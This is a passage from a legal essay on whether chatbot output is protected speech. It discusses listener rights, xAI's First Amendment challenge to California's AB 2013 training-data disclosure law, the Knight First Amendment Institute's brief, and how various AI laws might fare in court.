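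The objection is that people learn from almost everything. In *Zemel v. Rusk*, decided three weeks before *Lamont*, the Court let the State Department refuse to validate passports for travel to Cuba, even for a traveller who wanted to learn about the country. Chief Justice Earl Warren warned that a clever lawyer could describe nearly any restriction as reducing the flow of information, including the rule against walking into the White House uninvited. Jaffer's clients in *Roth* can answer that they object only to excluding reporters for their views. But if a right to receive information needs no speaker, it might cover thermometers and telescopes as well as chatbots.

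Listener rights could reasonably extend to language and no further. Unlike a thermometer's reading, a chatbot's answer consists of sentences that can express claims and arguments and persuade people. On that basis, listener rights could probably bring chatbot output under the First Amendment even without a human speaker, at least when a law targets the ideas in that output. But they would support less protection than a speaker's rights do. The listeners in *Mandel* and *TikTok* lost to government interests that had little to do with the ideas they wanted to hear, and Salib would give chatbot users only the weaker protection that applies to burdens on listening.

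Jaffer is not known to have taken a position on whether users have a right to receive AI outputs. In the TikTok and White House press corps disputes, the listeners wanted to hear from people, whether foreign publishers, the editors behind an algorithm, or White House reporters. He would protect listeners because self-government needs an informed public, and that reason does not obviously require a human author.

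### When companies invoke their users' rights

Courts often let a business assert its customers' rights. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court let booksellers invoke book buyers' rights to challenge a law restricting the display of sexual material. This makes sense when the business and its customers want the same thing, as they do when the state tries to keep a book off the shelves.

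The interests of a chatbot company and its users can diverge. If a state forbade companion chatbots from claiming to be licensed therapists, the company might argue that its users have a right to hear whatever its characters tell them. But a user who believes the claim is worse informed, and a right that exists for her benefit is a poor reason to let the company mislead her. A court that took listeners' interests seriously would ask whether the rule benefits her before accepting the company's account of what she wants.

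Jaffer has warned that social media companies want to co-opt the First Amendment by claiming to be editors. He is not known to have made the same complaint about companies that invoke their users' rights. He supported TikTok, so he does not think a listener's claim is suspect merely because a company benefits from it. But TikTok's users had also sued for themselves, and in *Roth* the listeners are the only plaintiffs. In *Garcia*, only the company that Garcia was suing represented Character.AI's users.

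*Murthy* makes this imbalance worse. A user who suspects that officials have pressed a developer to change its chatbot's answers would have to show that the pressure changed what she herself received. A company defending itself against a lawsuit can invoke the rights of millions of users in its defence without first proving that kind of injury or naming any of the users.

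## What government may regulate: xAI's challenge to California's training data law

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is not relying on its users' rights in its lawsuit against California. It claims a right of its own, to stay silent about the data it used to build the model. The case is therefore unlikely to settle whether Grok's output is speech, because the state wants words from the company, not from Grok. But it could decide how much the public gets to learn about chatbots, and the Knight First Amendment Institute has sided with the state.

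### What the law requires

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and developers have had to comply since January 1, 2026. Any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' owners or sources, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected the data. It exempts a few systems, such as defence systems available only to federal agencies.

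*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings. A summary might include a dataset's source and collection dates, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works. The summaries companies have posted so far are very general. OpenAI's groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. xAI's is similarly broad, so much of the practical dispute is about how much more detail the state could demand.

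### xAI's argument for silence

xAI sued in December 2025. It argues that AB 2013 compels it to speak, and that the First Amendment protects a choice to say nothing as much as a choice to say something. It also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

Laws that tell a speaker what to say normally face strict scrutiny. The main exception for businesses comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised no fee unless the client won must also disclose that losing clients might owe court costs. The Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers, so a business has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about its services. Under the *Zauderer* standard, government may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial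 information about what it offers, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdens speech.

xAI set out its objections to using lenient tests for such laws in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed in the Supreme Court to support drug companies fighting an Oregon law on price disclosure. The lawyer in *Zauderer* had chosen to advertise, and the state only made him finish the story. xAI would rather say nothing at all about its training data. It argues that the Supreme Court has never applied *Zauderer* except to correct misleading advertising.

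The lower courts have mostly rejected that narrow reading. In an April 2022 brief that Jaffer signed, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that every federal appeals court to consider the question had applied *Zauderer* more broadly. xAI quotes a 2015 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington to support its reading, but the Institute noted that the same court said in 2020 that it had not limited the standard that way. The Supreme Court could still adopt xAI's reading.

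xAI's other main objection is that California's theory has no stopping point. Consumers would like to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. If a state may demand anything that a customer might find useful, xAI argues, it may demand almost anything. Brett Kavanaugh raised the same worry as an appeals court judge in a 2014 case about labels on meat, although he voted to uphold the labels.

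This argument is harder to answer, and Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyer on it when the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal. The standard has some limits. It covers only facts about a company's own products, so it would not obviously reach the bankers' hours. The state must also point to a harm that is more than hypothetical and require no more than is reasonably necessary. But a court would give up most of those limits if it always accepted usefulness to consumers as a sufficient reason.

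xAI's trade secret argument seems weaker as a free speech claim. The company calls its training process the "secret sauce" that gives its models an edge, and it says that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. Jaffer and his colleagues had stressed in 2022 that *Zauderer* is concerned with burdens on speech, not with burdens in general. A company that loses a competitive advantage has suffered a real loss, but it is a loss of property, and xAI's claim for compensation addresses that more directly.

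### The March 2026 ruling and the appeal

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his opinion. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical information, for example, might reasonably ask whether a model was trained on medical data.

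xAI had argued that California's real aim was to change what Grok says, by putting pressure on the data behind it. This was the one point at which the case touched on output. Bernal noted that the language about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and he found nothing in the statute to suggest a plan to regulate or censor models because of their data.

He was inclined to think the required information factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the case was too far from misleading advertising for *Zauderer* to apply. He instead used the stricter *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech that asks whether a law directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing" but not a likelihood, so California won mainly because xAI had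 not yet proved enough.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. The court is considering only whether to suspend enforcement, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

The Ninth Circuit's own precedents support both sides. Much of the uncertainty comes from *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's rules requiring pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post certain notices. The Court said abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) say companies have since used that reasoning against much more mundane disclosures. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a required warning about radiation from phones carried in pockets. In 2024 it blocked a law that made social media companies report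 on how they handled hate speech and misinformation, partly because the state had defined the categories itself and they were politically charged. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be informally separating laws that require a company to explain how its product works from laws that make it criticise the product or adopt the government's view of it.

A ruling on climate disclosures, issued nine days before the xAI argument, fits that suggestion fairly well. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But the court found that the First Amendment probably bars the state from making them report emissions from sources they don't own or control, such as suppliers, or publish reports on their financial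 risks from climate change. Most of AB 2013 looks more like the part that survived, since a developer should know where it got its own data. The requirement to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose is probably the most open to attack, because it calls for a characterisation as well as a fact.

The test the courts choose will matter well beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad victory for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, would threaten laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety information. Even intermediate scrutiny would make it easier for companies to challenge and delay such laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief supporting California, still thinks the courts will probably favour the state.

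### The Knight Institute's brief

The Institute's own brief, filed in the appeal on July 22, 2026, began with the imbalance between what developers and everyone else know about AI systems. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), developers control information about how their systems are built, how they operate and how they affect what people read and see. Transparency laws can break up these "information monopolies" and help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

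The mention of citizens goes further than California's main argument, which is about helping people choose products. It could also weaken the case for lenient review, which courts give commercial disclosures on the ground that they help customers. The more a state stresses a disclosure's political value, the more easily a company can argue that the requirement regulates political speech.

The Institute wants a "relaxed standard of review" for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products and services. Its summary describes a test very similar to *Zauderer*, though it does not name the case. A court would consider whether the law advances the state's interest in informing users and whether it unduly burdens the company's speech. The Institute concludes that xAI has not shown a violation under this test. It supports the result Bernal reached but would apply a more lenient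 standard. It asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold his decision only on the First Amendment claim, leaving the trade secret and vagueness claims to others.

The Knight First Amendment Institute did not name Jaffer among the lawyers on its xAI brief, so the 2022 brief is better evidence of his own view. He filed it with Scott Wilkens and Alex Abdo, who also worked on the xAI brief, when the Texas social media law was before the Fifth Circuit. They argued that *Zauderer* should govern the parts of the law that required platforms to publish their content policies, report twice a year on enforcement and tell users why a post had been removed. They quoted a 1986 Supreme Court opinion that gives government "substantial leeway" over disclosure by businesses. The Institute used the same phrase when it announced the xAI brief.

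The platforms claimed that such duties were automatically invalid. Jaffer and his colleagues called this the "all" theory of the First Amendment and warned that it would "insulate the platforms from almost any kind of regulation". xAI's position is less extreme because it accepts that some disclosure laws are valid. But a rule that applied strict scrutiny whenever a company would rather not disclose something would come close to the outcome Jaffer and his colleagues feared. Jaffer very probably agrees with the Institute's brief, although he has not been quoted on the case.

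One important difference between the disputes is that the Texas disclosures concerned contract terms between a platform and its users, which is close to what *Zauderer* itself was about. Training data is more like an ingredient, a comparison that the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) makes in defending AB 2013. The 2022 brief offers some support for extending *Zauderer* to training data, because it relied on a case in which a court upheld labels on light bulbs that contained mercury. But Jaffer and his colleagues took no position on whether the Texas disclosure rules would pass the test, and they said that *Zauderer* would not cover a law that made platforms adopt policies rather than just publish their existing ones. By the same reasoning, a state could more easily make a developer publish its existing rules for political questions than make it write some.

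In November 2025, the Institute also opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, which would let federal law displace them. Preemption could remove AB 2013 without any ruling on free speech. The Institute can oppose preemption without defending every state AI law, since a state may have the power to legislate on chatbots and still violate the First Amendment in doing so.

### Four laws under both answers

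The xAI case could end without a ruling on whether chatbot output is speech, but the answer could determine whether other laws survive. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, argues that much depends on the kind of restriction, and that a law aimed at a point of view threatens users' rights far more than a general safety rule does. Lyons thinks much output is protected but can still be regulated. The lawyer Corbin Barthold is more sceptical of regulation and expects most current proposals to fail. Jaffer has not published a comparable analysis.

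A duty to publish a summary of training data would face much the same test whether or not a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech, because the summary is the company's own speech. Protecting the answers would help the developer mainly by letting it argue that the state was prying into an editorial process.

Whether output is speech also matters little for a law requiring chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine, because hardly anyone would dispute that fact about the product. If output is speech, though, the developer can also argue that the notice interferes with it. One of the rules in *NIFLA* would have surrounded a billboard reading "Choose Life" with a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages, and the Court thought this would drown out the message. One line at the start of a conversation would not do that, but a reminder in every reply of an interactive novel might.

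Whether a chatbot's output is speech probably matters most when someone sues over its harmful advice. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges did not want to discourage publishers from spreading ideas. If a chatbot gave the same advice and its output was not speech, the case would resemble a defective product case, and a jury could decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Garcia's lawyers framed their case against Character.AI in roughly this way.

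If the output was speech, the developer would rely on the mushroom case but might not win, because the publisher in that case had trusted its authors and a developer has no author to trust. A chatbot also answers one person who has described her own situation, which makes it more like a doctor than an encyclopedia, and patients can sue doctors for careless advice. Lyons's distinction between protection and immunity leaves room for this kind of liability.

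Barthold's scepticism is most convincing for laws that ban outputs criticising officials. Such a ban would almost certainly fail if output is speech, and might well fail even if it is not. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court said that government may outlaw libel, which the First Amendment does not protect, but may not outlaw only the libel that criticises the government. It added that a city may punish flag burning under a general rule against outdoor fires, but not under a rule against dishonouring the flag. A law aimed at a machine's criticism of the governor has the same fault, and Sunstein's emphasis on users gives a court another reason to strike it down. Still, no court has applied *R.A.V.* to text without a speaker, and a state that wanted to silence chatbots would have its best chance if courts had already ruled that none of their output is speech.

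Laws that actually restrict output are usually harder to judge. Minnesota has banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI is challenging the ban as a content-based restriction on speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) records that a judge refused to block the law in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and that xAI appealed. The law targets content, but it protects the people pictured and does not restrict political argument. A court could treat the images as speech and still uphold the ban if it found the law narrow enough.
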